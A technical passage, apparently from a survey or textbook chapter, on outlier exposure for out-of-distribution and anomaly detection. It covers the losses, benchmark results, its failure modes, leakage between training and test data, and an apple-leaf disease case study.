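The next step is to remove overlap. If cats remain among the auxiliary outliers, the detector gets contradictory labels for them. If the auxiliary data include anomaly types used in the test, those types are no longer unseen, and the test result will be too optimistic. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore removed the CIFAR images from Tiny Images and the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet set from ImageNet-22K. A smaller collection, 300K Random Images, also leaves out scene types often used as test anomalies,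 according to *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (2021).

*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes the original method as allowing the auxiliary outliers to overlap with the test anomalies, but Hendrycks and colleagues required the two sets to be disjoint. The time-series benchmark also keeps them separate, by dividing its anomalous data sets into two groups and taking the auxiliary outliers from the group not used for the test.

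### The loss

Many detectors start from a classifier that already sorts normal data into $k$ classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Such a classifier gives each class a probability, and a low maximum probability suggests an anomaly. Outlier exposure adds a term that rewards the classifier for spreading its probability evenly over the classes when it sees an auxiliary outlier $x'$:

$$L = -\ln f_y(x) \;+\; \lambda\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\ln f_c(x')\right).$$

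Here $f_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $y$ is the true class of the normal example $x$. With ten classes, the term in brackets is smallest when every class gets 10%, where it equals $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. If the classifier gives one class 91% and the others 1% each, the term rises to 4.15. Hendrycks and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text. They chose these values using artificial anomalies, such as scrambled or colour-inverted images, so they needed no examples of the test anomalies.

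A plain normal-versus-outlier detector needs no classes. Its loss is the same cross-entropy as in the basic procedure, with auxiliary outliers in place of noise:

$$L = -\ln\big(1-\hat y(x)\big) - \ln \hat y(x').$$

Some detectors also keep the normal data close together in feature space. With $\phi(x)$ as the network's features, the hypersphere loss is

$$L = \|\phi(x)\|^2 - \ln\!\big(1-e^{-\|\phi(x')\|^2}\big).$$

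The first term pulls normal data towards the origin, and the second pushes outliers away from it. Without outliers, only the first term is left, which is the Deep SVDD loss with the centre at the origin.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out how the multi-class loss differs from the plain one. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that $x$ is normal rather than auxiliary, and let $m(x)$ be the probability of its most likely class if it is normal. If $\lambda$ equals the ratio of auxiliary to normal data, the ideal classifier's highest class probability is

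$$r(x)\left(m(x)-\frac1k\right)+\frac1k.$$

The score therefore combines the density ratio with how clearly the input belongs to one class. With ten classes, a picture that is 90% likely to be normal but, if normal, could equally be a cat or a dog scores 0.46. A picture that is 40% likely to be normal but, if normal, is certainly a ship gets the same score. Combining them is a disadvantage if real anomalies have the same distribution as the auxiliary outliers, because $r(x)$ alone would then be the best score. If they don't, the class information makes the score less dependent on the choice of auxiliary data.

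Bitterwolf and colleagues trained three methods in the same way: the multi-class loss, a plain detector that shared its network with the classifier, and a classifier with an extra outlier class. All three performed similarly, but the uniform loss is easier to add to an existing classifier. Adding a class to a finished classifier disrupts its features, so *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on plant diseases, retrained the extra-class version from general pretrained weights.

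Newer methods change what the network learns from the outliers. *AOE* (2026) replaces the uniform target with a softened version of the classifier's own predictions, so an image of a wolf used as an outlier can keep a higher probability for "dog" than for "truck". The benefit shrinks when the outliers resemble none of the classes, because the softened targets are then almost uniform. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) learns one set of feature directions for normal data and another for auxiliary outliers, and its score depends on which set reconstructs an input better.

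### The 2018 results

Hendrycks and colleagues trained finished classifiers further, adding auxiliary outliers to the normal data. For most of the image classifiers, this meant ten more passes through the normal data. They tested each classifier on several kinds of anomaly, from artificial noise to photographs of unfamiliar scenes. The table gives the mean AUC.

| Normal data | Auxiliary outliers | Before | After |
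|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Tiny Images | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Tiny Images | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | Tiny Images | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Photographs in 200 classes (Tiny ImageNet) | ImageNet-22K | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Scenes (Places365) | ImageNet-22K | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia | 0.827 | 0.977 |
| Short questions (TREC) | Wikipedia | 0.821 | 0.993 |
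| Film reviews (SST) | Wikipedia | 0.616 | 0.893 |

With anomalies as the positive class, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. Classification error rose only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%.

The auxiliary outliers didn't have to resemble the anomalies to help. Exposure to web photographs raised the house-number classifier's AUC on icons and emojis from 0.964 to 0.998. Despite the average gains, some cases barely improved, mostly where the anomalies were very close to the normal data. On scenes from 69 categories outside Places365, for example, AUC rose only from 0.615 to 0.631.

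The variety of the auxiliary outliers mattered more than their quantity. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the mean area under the precision–recall curve was 0.785 when the outliers came from ten CIFAR-100 classes and 0.851 when they came from 30. Adding more classes barely helped. Using only 50,000 of the Tiny Images made almost no difference.

### What the paper found about noise

Hendrycks and colleagues tried using images distorted with noise as outliers in place of real unrelated data, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new anomalies. They also write that adding Gaussian noise to normal examples does not teach a network to recognise unseen anomalies when the normal data are complex. They give no figures for either claim.

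Both statements are about noisy copies of normal images, so the paper does not test the basic procedure, in which the outliers are pure Gaussian noise. Hein and colleagues used random and shuffled pixels, which are closer to pure noise, and these didn't help detect photographs of other objects either.

With the default settings of Lee and colleagues' code, training with their GAN's generated images raised mean AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.881 to 0.896. Outlier exposure then raised it to 0.972. On CIFAR-100, mean AUC rose from 0.672 to 0.693 with the GAN, then to 0.779 with outlier exposure. Hendrycks and colleagues applied outlier exposure to the network that had already trained with the GAN, so both may have contributed to the final scores, but real images clearly added much more.

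Generated images have improved a great deal since then. *Dream the Impossible* (2023) used a diffusion model, which generates pictures from text, to make 100,000 outliers for CIFAR-100. With normal images as the positive class, FPR95 was 40.3%, compared with 54.3% for the 300K Random Images, although AUC was slightly lower (0.902 against 0.913). The diffusion model had itself learned from a huge number of real pictures, so this result doesn't support using simple noise. Adding Gaussian noise to the model's text embeddings instead produced pictures that tended either to still show the normal class or to be very far from it, and they were less useful for training.

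### Why real images are more informative

In almost all photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours and edges tend to continue for some distance. Noise has none of this structure, so a classifier can recognise it from a small patch without learning what the normal pictures show. If the outliers are also photographs, the classifier has to use something else, such as the shapes of objects, to tell them from the normal pictures.

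The density ratio gives a more exact explanation. As a simplification, suppose the density of normal pictures is $p(x) = a(x)\,b(x)$, where $a$ describes the fine structure that all photographs share and $b$ describes the content. Auxiliary photographs have the same fine structure but different content, so their density is $q(x) = a(x)\,c(x)$. The ratio is then

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{a(x)\,b(x)}{a(x)\,c(x)} = \frac{b(x)}{c(x)},$$

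and the fine structure cancels out. With uniform noise, $q$ is constant, so the ideal classifier ranks pictures by $a(x)\,b(x)$. Suppose a house number is so smooth that its $a$ is 1,000 times that of a typical cat picture, while its $b$ is 100 times lower. A cat detector trained perfectly against uniform noise would rate the house number as more normal than the cat. One trained against real photographs would not, provided $c$ is similar for both pictures.

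Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) found a very similar effect in practice in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*. They trained Glow, a generative network that estimates the density of an image, on CIFAR-10. It gave house numbers higher densities than CIFAR-10 pictures, so using low density as the anomaly score gave an AUC of only 0.09. They then trained a second Glow network on Tiny Images and subtracted its log density from the first one's, which gives the logarithm of $p/q$. This raised the AUC to 0.94 for house numbers and from 0.52 to 0.67 for the objects in CIFAR-100.

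Glow networks trained on quite different sets of photographs also ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96. Most of the estimated density therefore came from the shared structure. These estimates come from one type of network, and a real classifier trained on noise is usually far from ideal, so it may make different mistakes. But the result shows that even a perfect solution to the noise task could be a bad detector of unfamiliar objects.

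In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff and colleagues tested the importance of fine structure by blurring the auxiliary outliers. Even a little blur made a detector trained on 64 ImageNet pictures much worse. They conclude that real images are informative because they contain structure at many scales. Blurring also makes the outliers easier to recognise, since the classifier can distinguish them from normal images by sharpness alone. Both explanations may be right, because removing the fine structure creates this shortcut.

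### How few images are enough

Researchers usually test these detectors on a data set with labelled classes, treating one class as normal and all the others as test anomalies, and repeat the test for every class. Ruff and colleagues did this with 30 ImageNet classes, using auxiliary outliers from elsewhere in ImageNet. An ordinary classifier needed only 64 random outliers to beat the best earlier method, which had used tens of thousands and reached an AUC of 0.857. With all available outliers, the classifier reached 0.977. On CIFAR-10, 128 outliers were enough to compete with the best methods that used none.

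*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) extended these experiments. By then a better method without auxiliary outliers had reached 0.916 on the ImageNet test, and the classifier needed about 256 outliers to beat it. That is still few for images with so many pixels, and far fewer than the number of noise samples needed to fill the same space. However, the auxiliary images came from the same source as the anomalies and probably had a similar style, so 256 holiday photographs could not be expected to help a detector for hospital scans as much.

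The same team found that variety among the outliers mattered less than in the 2018 experiments. Outliers from a single class could work well. For example, a network trained to distinguish cars from beavers was also good at distinguishing cars from other things. Variety may have mattered less because the normal data came from one class instead of ten. When Liznerski and colleagues reversed the test, treating all classes but one as normal, the detectors needed more outliers.

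They also tried training with a single outlier. In an evolutionary search, they started with 64 random pictures, trained a detector on each, and repeatedly replaced the less useful pictures with others similar to the more useful ones. The table shows the mean AUC for the best and worst outliers they found. The ImageNet figures cover ten normal classes.

| Single outlier | CIFAR-10, hypersphere | CIFAR-10, classifier | ImageNet, hypersphere | ImageNet, classifier |
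|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.777 | 0.699 | 0.793 | 0.755 |
| Worst | 0.433 | 0.316 | 0.392 | 0.263 |

The 0.793 shows how much one picture can contribute at best. A user could not expect this result, because the search chose the picture by its AUC on the test anomalies and took nine days for each normal class. With the worst pictures, the detectors did worse than guessing. For the hypersphere detector, the best single picture was about as useful as 32 random ones.

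### When one-class methods are still better

One-class methods learn a compact region around the normal data. The hypersphere detector is a one-class method, although it can also use outliers. With a single outlier picture, it did better than the ordinary classifier, whether that picture was the best or the worst one. With random outliers, it stayed ahead until there were about 8 of them on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet, after which the classifier was slightly better.

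The one-class approach also has an advantage when the auxiliary outliers are uninformative. ImageNet photographs tell a detector little about the factory defects in MVTec AD, because a classifier can separate screws from cats without learning what a damaged screw looks like. Adding more of these photographs made almost no difference. With the full set, the hypersphere detector reached an AUC of about 0.70 and the classifier 0.66, while PatchCore, which uses no outliers, scores about 0.99.

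On the simple images of MNIST (digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes), the hypersphere detector needed only one outlier to be competitive, whereas the classifier needed many. Even with all the outliers, neither did much better than Deep SVDD, which used none. On Fashion-MNIST, the AUCs were 0.873 for the hypersphere detector, 0.864 for the classifier and 0.863 for Deep SVDD.

For ordinary photographs, a large pretrained model may make auxiliary outliers unnecessary. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pictures with captions, can compare an image with the phrases "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of something". Liznerski and colleagues used this comparison as an anomaly score, with no further training, and got an AUC of 0.9988 on the 30 ImageNet classes. Training CLIP with auxiliary outliers raised the AUC only to 0.9990. On MNIST, CLIP alone scored 0.59, and training with handwritten letters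 as outliers raised this to 0.96. CLIP's original training data may have included many of the "anomalous" objects, which may explain part of its success.

### Adding auxiliary texts

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) tested how detection changes as auxiliary texts are added. Its detector looks for texts that a language model was not trained to handle, such as a recipe sent to a model that summarises news. The model represents each word or part of a word as a vector. Earlier detectors often averaged these vectors, which can hide unusual ones, so AP-OOD learns which vectors to give more weight. Its loss for auxiliary texts has the same form as the hypersphere loss.

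One experiment used a model trained to summarise BBC articles, with 10,000 web texts as auxiliary outliers. Another used an English–French translation model with 100,000 auxiliary texts. The table gives FPR95 with normal texts as the positive class, so lower values mean the detector accepts fewer unfamiliar texts.

| Unfamiliar texts | No auxiliary texts | With auxiliary texts |
|---|---|---|
| *Summarisation* | | |
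| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 12.9% | 0.05% |
| Articles from 38 other publications | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| Reddit posts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Casual dialogues | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Mean** | **4.7%** | **0.1%** |
| *Translation* | | |
| Koran | 91.1% | 11.6% |
| Subtitles | 66.4% | 29.3% |
| IT | 21.9% | 16.9% |
| Medical | 61.6% | 79.8% |
| Law | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| **Mean of all eight sets** | **75.3%** | **49.4%** |

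For summarisation, mean AUC rose steadily as Hofmann and colleagues added auxiliary texts. The gain came from better detection of news by other publishers, which most resembles the normal data. Reddit posts and dialogues were easy to detect even without the added texts. For translation, the average improved greatly, but the detector accepted more legal and medical texts as normal than before, so extra auxiliary data can make some anomalies harder to catch.

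The figures without auxiliary texts are slightly better than they should be, because the researchers used some of those texts to choose the detector's settings. The auxiliary texts also made the choice of detector less important. Deep SVDD, which uses no outliers, had a mean FPR95 of 27.8% on summarisation. With the 10,000 auxiliary texts, Deep SAD got 0.7% and an ordinary classifier got 1.0%, close to AP-OOD's 0.1%.

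### When only noise is left

Auxiliary data are useful when they share the basic structure of the normal data but differ in content. For many detectors, no such data exist. Hofmann and colleagues give the examples of translation from a less widely spoken language, where other text may be scarce, and machine sounds, where recordings of faults are rare. Recordings of other machines are easier to get, but they may only teach a detector to tell machines apart, not to recognise faults.

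Suitable auxiliary data is even harder to find for tables, because it needs the same columns as the normal data. In the card payment data, the publishers computed 28 of the 30 features from confidential originals, so no outside data set has matching columns. Another bank's records in the same format wouldn't help either, because labelling them as anomalies would teach the detector to flag ordinary customers.

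A bank in this position still has its few labelled frauds and any outliers it can generate. Random noise may be enough for a table with few columns. With more columns, shuffled features or noise in a latent space can partly replace auxiliary data, because they preserve some of the structure of real payments.

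## How outlier exposure fails

Even for photographs and text, where auxiliary data are easy to find, training a detector with auxiliary outliers can make it perform worse. It can also harm the classifier the detector is built on, or produce test scores that overstate how well the detector will work in use.

### Learning the source instead of the content

Auxiliary outliers usually come from a different data set than the normal data. The two sets differ in content and also in camera, cropping, resizing and compression. A classifier can use any of these differences, and the technical ones are often easier to learn.

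The fine structure of photographs cancels out of the density ratio only if the normal and auxiliary pictures share it. Suppose instead that each source has its own compression pattern, 1,000 times as common there as in the other. If an anomaly photographed with the normal camera shows something 100 times as common among the auxiliary pictures, its density ratio is 1,000/100 = 10, so the ideal classifier accepts it. If a normal object is 100 times as common among the normal pictures but its photograph has the auxiliary compression pattern, the ratio is 100/1,000 = 0.1, so the classifier flags it. A factory that replaced its camera could therefore get many false alarms about good products.

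*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that leading detectors often reject pictures of normal classes when the style of the picture changes. A simple model of low-level image statistics detected such changes almost perfectly. In *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), detectors flagged familiar classes in an unfamiliar style more readily than unfamiliar classes when both were similarly far from the normal data. These tests cover detectors in general, but training on auxiliary outliers from another source directly rewards the same mistake.

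Semantically coherent benchmarks sort test pictures by what they show. If cars are a normal class, a picture of a car counts as normal whichever data set it came from. The auxiliary pictures are unlabelled and include some of the normal classes. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives results for such a benchmark. The next table shows them beside results for a standard benchmark from *AOE*. CIFAR-10 is the normal data in both, and the auxiliary outliers come from Tiny ImageNet. For FPR95, normal data are the positive class here and in the rest of this section, unless stated otherwise.

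| Benchmark | No outliers, FPR95 / AUC | Outlier exposure, FPR95 / AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, similar anomalies | 48.2% / 0.880 | 19.8% / 0.948 |
| Standard, distant anomalies | 31.7% / 0.907 | 13.1% / 0.960 |
| Semantically coherent | 46.0% / 0.929 | 50.5% / 0.889 |

Outlier exposure helps a great deal on the standard benchmark but hurts on the coherent one. This is probably only partly because the network learns to recognize which source a picture came from. The coherent benchmark also leaves normal classes in the auxiliary pictures, while the standard one removes them, so on the coherent benchmark outlier exposure trains the network to be unsure about pictures of normal classes.

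Peng and colleagues address this by sorting the auxiliary pictures before using them. They first train a classifier on the labelled normal data for 30 passes, then compare its confidence on each auxiliary picture with its confidence on the labelled ones. An auxiliary picture that scores higher than 90% of the labelled ones joins the normal data under its predicted class, and one that scores lower than 70% of them becomes an outlier. The method sets aside the rest. Combined with a loss that pulls each class together in feature space, this sorting reduced FPR95 to 13.1% and raised AUC to 0.975. Without the middle group, FPR95 was 20.5%. The results are sensitive to the cut-offs, and one poor pair raised FPR95 to 87%.

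A simpler precaution is to take normal data and outliers from the same source, or at least to crop, resize and compress them in the same way.

### Outliers in the wrong place

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra outlier class. The network could flag bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but could not reliably flag hamsters and mice, which are closer to the normal classes.

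A network learns the features that its training task requires. In another experiment from the same paper, a classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and a detector based on distances between features had an AUC of only 0.54 for dogs. Auxiliary outliers can fix this if they force the network to learn the missing distinction, but training on skyscrapers as outliers would not help it tell dogs from cats. Features that help detect one set of anomalies also may not help detect others. Keeping only the 32 feature directions most useful for detecting one set improved detection of that set, but made textures and nature photographs harder to detect.

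*AOE* reports a similar imbalance on ImageNet, with 200 classes as normal data and the other 800 as auxiliary outliers. Outlier exposure raised AUC from 0.833 to 0.845 on anomalies similar to the normal data, but lowered it from 0.901 to 0.882 on more distant ones such as textures. T2FNorm, a training method that uses no outliers, reached 0.934 on the distant anomalies.

Outlier exposure can also worsen detection on sensor recordings. In one test in *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the auxiliary outliers came from the same kind of sensor as the normal data, and the anomalies came from other kinds. These outliers raised mean FPR95 from 3.3% to 4.2% on recordings with several channels, and from 1.3% to 5.6% on a mixed group of less common sensor types. Swapping the sources of the outliers and anomalies gave a larger and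 more varied set of outliers, and mean FPR95 fell from 6.1% to 4.9%.

Small defects are an extreme case. On MVTec AD, photographs of everyday objects taught detectors almost nothing about damaged products.

One remedy is to move the outliers closer to the normal data. MixOE blends auxiliary outliers with normal examples, and adding it to the time-series detector reduced the 4.2% to 3.0%. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, use no auxiliary data at all and mix the features of two normal examples from different classes:

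$$h_{\text{out}} = \lambda h_i + (1-\lambda)h_j.$$

In a well-trained classifier, the features of every class tend to gather at about the same distance from a common centre. With ten evenly spread classes, a point halfway between two of them is only two-thirds as far from the centre. BootOOD trains the network to place such mixtures of classes closer to the centre than real normal examples. Wang and colleagues report results competitive with outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. The method suits anomalies that fall between known classes, such as an unfamiliar breed of bird. It needs at least two normal classes, and it has no obvious use for detecting defects such as a scratch on a screw.

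### Uniform targets for outliers that resemble a class

With uniform targets, a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks must learn to rate a school bus as no more likely to be a truck than a cat. But a bus and a truck share wheels, windows and a box-like shape. Training the network to ignore these features in buses may also lower its confidence on real trucks, so that it wrongly flags more of them as anomalies.

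*AOE* calls this over-softening. The margin in its analysis is the gap between the average scores of normal data and outliers, not the gap between one normal class and another. With $K$ classes, it has the upper bound

$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_i}} - s - \tfrac12\, s(1-s)\,v^2 + \mathcal R, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-\mu_o}}.$$

Here the gap between the network's two largest raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities, averages $\mu_i$ on normal data and $\mu_o$ on outliers. The gap's variance on outliers is $v^2$, and $\mathcal R$ stands for smaller terms.

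The paper's claim that flattening the predictions on outliers too far reduces the margin depends on its experiments, although the paper says this bound shows it. The bound's main terms suggest the opposite. With ten classes and $v^2 = 1$, the two terms for outliers subtract 0.57 when the average lead is 2 and only 0.15 when it is zero, where uniform targets push it. An upper bound also cannot show that the actual margin shrinks.

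AOE softens its targets by dividing the raw outputs for an outlier by a temperature $T$ before converting them to probabilities. If the outputs for the bus are 3 for truck and 0 for the other two classes, the classifier gives truck 91%. With $T = 3$, the target for truck is 58%, so training still lowers the confidence but preserves the bus's resemblance to a truck. AOE learns $T$ during training, between 1 and 10, and does not use it afterwards. The table compares FPR95 for uniform targets and for AOE when it learns $T$ together with the network.

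| Normal data | Anomalies | Uniform targets | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distant | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Distant | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | Similar | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Distant | 35.2% | 33.1% |

AOE's gains are consistent but mostly small. In the row with the largest gain, results varied by two to three percentage points between runs. Two control versions, which appear to give outliers random targets, also beat uniform targets in that row, with 51.2% and 50.2%. Some of AOE's advantage may therefore not come from preserving resemblances. A simpler response to the problem would be to remove the outliers that most resemble a normal class, much as Peng and colleagues set aside uncertain pictures.

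### Losing accuracy on the main task

The classification loss trains the network to be confident on normal images, while the outlier loss trains the same network to be uncertain on anything that resembles an outlier, so the two can interfere with each other.

Standard outlier exposure usually lowers accuracy on ordinary test images only slightly. In the *AOE* comparison, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10, from 77.3% to 76.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 86.4% to 85.8% on ImageNet-200. DOE, a variant that makes the outliers harder during training, lowered ImageNet-200 accuracy to 79.9%.

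Changed conditions can make the loss of accuracy much larger. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compares two CIFAR-10 classifiers on altered versions of the normal data and reports that the one trained with outlier exposure was over 10% less accurate. A likely reason is that an altered picture of a ship partly resembles the outliers, for which the network has learned to give every class nearly the same score. A small disturbance can then change which class scores highest. Such a classifier may do well in validation and then make more mistakes when conditions such as the weather change.

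Freezing the classifier avoids the problem. Shen and colleagues tested a version of their subspace method that does this and trains only the feature directions used for detection. On ImageNet-1K, the standard 1,000-class dataset, its FPR95 was 46.8%, compared with 61.9% for standard outlier exposure and 36.3% for the full subspace method. It trained in about a tenth of the full method's time. Because the network was frozen, accuracy stayed at 68.7%, whereas further training with outliers raised it to about 76% for the other two methods. In this case the extra training on normal data evidently outweighed any harm from the outliers.

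### Better on one measure, worse on another

In the subspace method, let $U_{\text{in}}$ be the feature directions for normal data and $U_{\text{aux}}$ those for auxiliary outliers. If $z$ is the feature vector of an input, scaled to length 1, the score is

$$S(x) = \|z_{\text{aux}} - U_{\text{aux}}U_{\text{aux}}^{\top}z_{\text{aux}}\|^2 - \|z_{\text{in}} - U_{\text{in}}U_{\text{in}}^{\top}z_{\text{in}}\|^2,$$

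where $z_{\text{in}}$ and $z_{\text{aux}}$ are $z$ minus the average of the normal data and of the outliers. Each term is the error left after reconstructing the input from one set of directions, so normal inputs should get high scores.

Shen and colleagues tested the method with a broad set of outliers from ImageNet-21K, and again with normal data and outliers both taken from ImageNet-1K.

| Normal data | Auxiliary outliers | Outlier exposure, FPR95 / AUC | Subspace method, FPR95 / AUC |
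|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, all classes | ImageNet-21K | 61.94% / 0.816 | 36.32% / 0.911 |
| ImageNet-1K, 100 classes | ImageNet-1K, 800 other classes | 69.17% / 0.858 | 63.57% / 0.808 |

In the second test, the subspace method has a better FPR95 than outlier exposure but a worse AUC. FPR95 is the share of anomalies accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal pictures, whereas AUC covers all thresholds. Subtracting the AUC from 1 gives the average share of anomalies accepted as the share of normal pictures accepted goes from 0 to 100%. That average is 14.2% for outlier exposure and 19.2% for the subspace method. Thresholds that accept more than 95% of normal pictures can account for at most 1.5 points of this five-point difference, so the subspace method must accept more anomalies than outlier exposure at some stricter thresholds.

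Which detector is better depends on the threshold in use. A system that must accept 95% of normal pictures would benefit from the subspace method, while one that can send a third of its inputs to a human reviewer might do better with outlier exposure. Neither measure is quite right for the bank, since rejecting 5% of ordinary payments would mean about 14,200 false alarms in two days. The bank should compare detectors at the false alarm rate it can handle.

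Shen and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off but take the result as a sign that their method does not depend solely on diverse outliers. Diversity does seem to matter, because the improvement in FPR95 shrank from 26 points to 6 and AUC fell instead of rising. But the second test also had fewer normal classes, so it does not isolate the effect of the outliers.

Detectors that improve on one kind of anomaly can also get worse on another. Mahalanobis++, which measures how far an input's features are from the normal ones and uses no outliers, had an FPR95 of 71.2% on ImageNet anomalies similar to the normal data and 27.9% on distant ones. The subspace method lowered the FPR95 on similar anomalies to 41.2% but raised it on distant ones to 31.5%. Mahalanobis++ also had a lower average FPR95 than standard outlier exposure on the main ImageNet-1K tests, at 49.5% against 61.9%.

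### Overlap between auxiliary outliers and test anomalies

If the auxiliary outliers include the test anomalies, a detector will seem better at detecting unseen types of anomaly than it is. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* warns that a detector could memorise the signature of each test data set, which would inflate AUC and make studies hard to compare. Its benchmark therefore keeps the auxiliary outliers separate from the test anomalies.

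Pretraining can reintroduce overlap between the training data and the test anomalies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* plots AUC against accuracy for 54 image classifiers, using anomalies from ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet-21K pictures whose classes do not overlap with the normal ones. The best models pretrained on ImageNet-21K have much higher AUC than other strong models with nearly the same accuracy, probably because they had already learned to recognise the "unfamiliar" objects. A careful test therefore checks the pretraining data as well as removing duplicates from the auxiliary outliers.

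Overlap between the training outliers and the test anomalies does no harm if the same anomalies will occur in use, since the detector should learn from every available example. But it is a mistake to report the result as evidence about new types of anomaly. Strictly separating the two sets may also exclude the most useful outliers and make the method look worse than it would be in practice.

### A case from apple orchards

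In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Devesh Shah tested several of these methods on a classifier that sorts apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class, using a data set of 15,675 photographs. For auxiliary outliers, Shah used 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a collection of objects outside the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. The test anomalies were cars, textures and flowers. The table gives AUC before the slash and FPR95 after it. Shah does not say which class is positive for FPR95.

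| Method | Accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.934 | 0.482 / 100% | 0.775 / 94% | 0.415 / 100% |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | 0.942 | 0.751 / 90% | 0.844 / 66% | 0.794 / 75% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.936 | 0.873 / 55% | 0.933 / 28% | 0.826 / 85% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 0.923 | 0.938 / 31% | 0.942 / 23% | 0.952 / 21% |
| WOODS | 0.916 | 0.777 / 86% | 0.874 / 60% | 0.762 / 85% |
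| Extra outlier class | 0.944 | 1.000 / 0% | 1.000 / 0% | 0.999 / 0.1% |

Outlier exposure was much better than the ordinary classifier and cost no accuracy. But on flowers, the anomalies most similar to leaves, it had a worse FPR95 than the version with separate outputs, which used no outliers. Shah also scored flowers by their distance to the nearest training examples in the ordinary classifier's feature space. That gave an AUC of 0.81, almost as good as outlier exposure, with no further training. (The ordinary classifier's AUC on flowers is 0.415 in the study's table and 0.58 in its text. The two nearly add up to 1, so one may have the score reversed.)

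Energy fine-tuning uses the same outliers with a different loss. It computes an energy from the raw class outputs $f_c$,

$$E(x) = -\ln\sum_c e^{f_c(x)},$$

then lowers the energy of normal pictures and raises that of outliers. The network can therefore give a flower low outputs for every class, a difference that disappears when it converts the outputs to probabilities. This was the best method apart from the extra class, at a cost of about one percentage point of accuracy.

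Training was fragile with so few pictures. When the outlier loss had too much weight and the learning rate was too high, the classifier began to give uniform predictions on leaves too. Training with outliers from the start did not converge reliably, so Shah started from a trained classifier, lowered the learning rate and used only the classification loss at first. WOODS, which learns from an unlabelled mixture of normal pictures and outliers, lost 20% of its validation accuracy in early runs until Shah limited the weight of one part of its loss.

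The extra outlier class has almost perfect scores, although in the test with keyboards and porcupines such a class worked only for anomalies similar to its training outliers. Shah treats it as an approximate upper bound because it assumes labelled outliers from the start. The scores may also be high because the network learned to recognise the orchard photographs by their source, since the outliers and test anomalies all came from outside the orchard data. The study reports that the outliers and test sets are disjoint, but describes no check for flowers or vehicles among the outliers. Leaves of another crop, photographed with the same cameras, would be a harder test and more useful to a farmer.

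### Which failures Gaussian outliers share

Gaussian outliers also miss the real anomalies, and in high dimensions they do worse than photographs of other objects. A network trained on cups and skyscrapers learned something about bottles, but random pixels are so far from every photograph that Hein and colleagues' classifiers learned nothing useful from them about unfamiliar objects.

Random pixels also offer an even easier shortcut than a camera's compression pattern, because no photograph looks like noise. Unlike a detector that relies on that pattern, one that has only learned to reject noise will probably accept photographs from a new camera. It will probably also accept most anomalies. Adding noise to the features of normal pictures avoids this shortcut, since the originals and the noisy copies come from the same source. A detector trained this way may still raise false alarms after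 a change of camera if the change affects features that hardly varied before.

Random pixels resemble none of the classes, so training a classifier to make uniform predictions on them does not conflict with learning any class. This may be why training on noise did not reduce ordinary accuracy for Hein and colleagues. Noise close to normal features is riskier if the main classifier also trains on it, which may be why noisy copies of those features did badly in Du and colleagues' object detector but not in SimpleNet.

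Gaussian noise cannot contain the test anomalies, so it rules out the most direct kind of leakage. But labelled anomalies can still influence the result through the choice of noise scale, as they did for SimpleNet, or through a pretrained network that was trained on similar objects. Changing the noise can also improve FPR95 while lowering AUC, because it changes how the detector ranks inputs.

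## Testing whether the detector catches real anomalies

The most reliable way to check a detector for these faults is to test it on real anomalies that were not used to train it or choose its settings. *Systematic Construction of Anomaly Detection Benchmarks from Real Data* (Emmott, Das and colleagues, 2013) requires test anomalies to come from a real process that differs from the one behind the normal data. Random noise and points from the tails of the normal data's distribution don't meet that requirement.

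### Setting the threshold

One part of the normal data trains the detector, another sets the threshold, and a third measures the final false alarm rate. If the data have dates, the third part should be the most recent, because customers' habits and machines' behaviour change over time.

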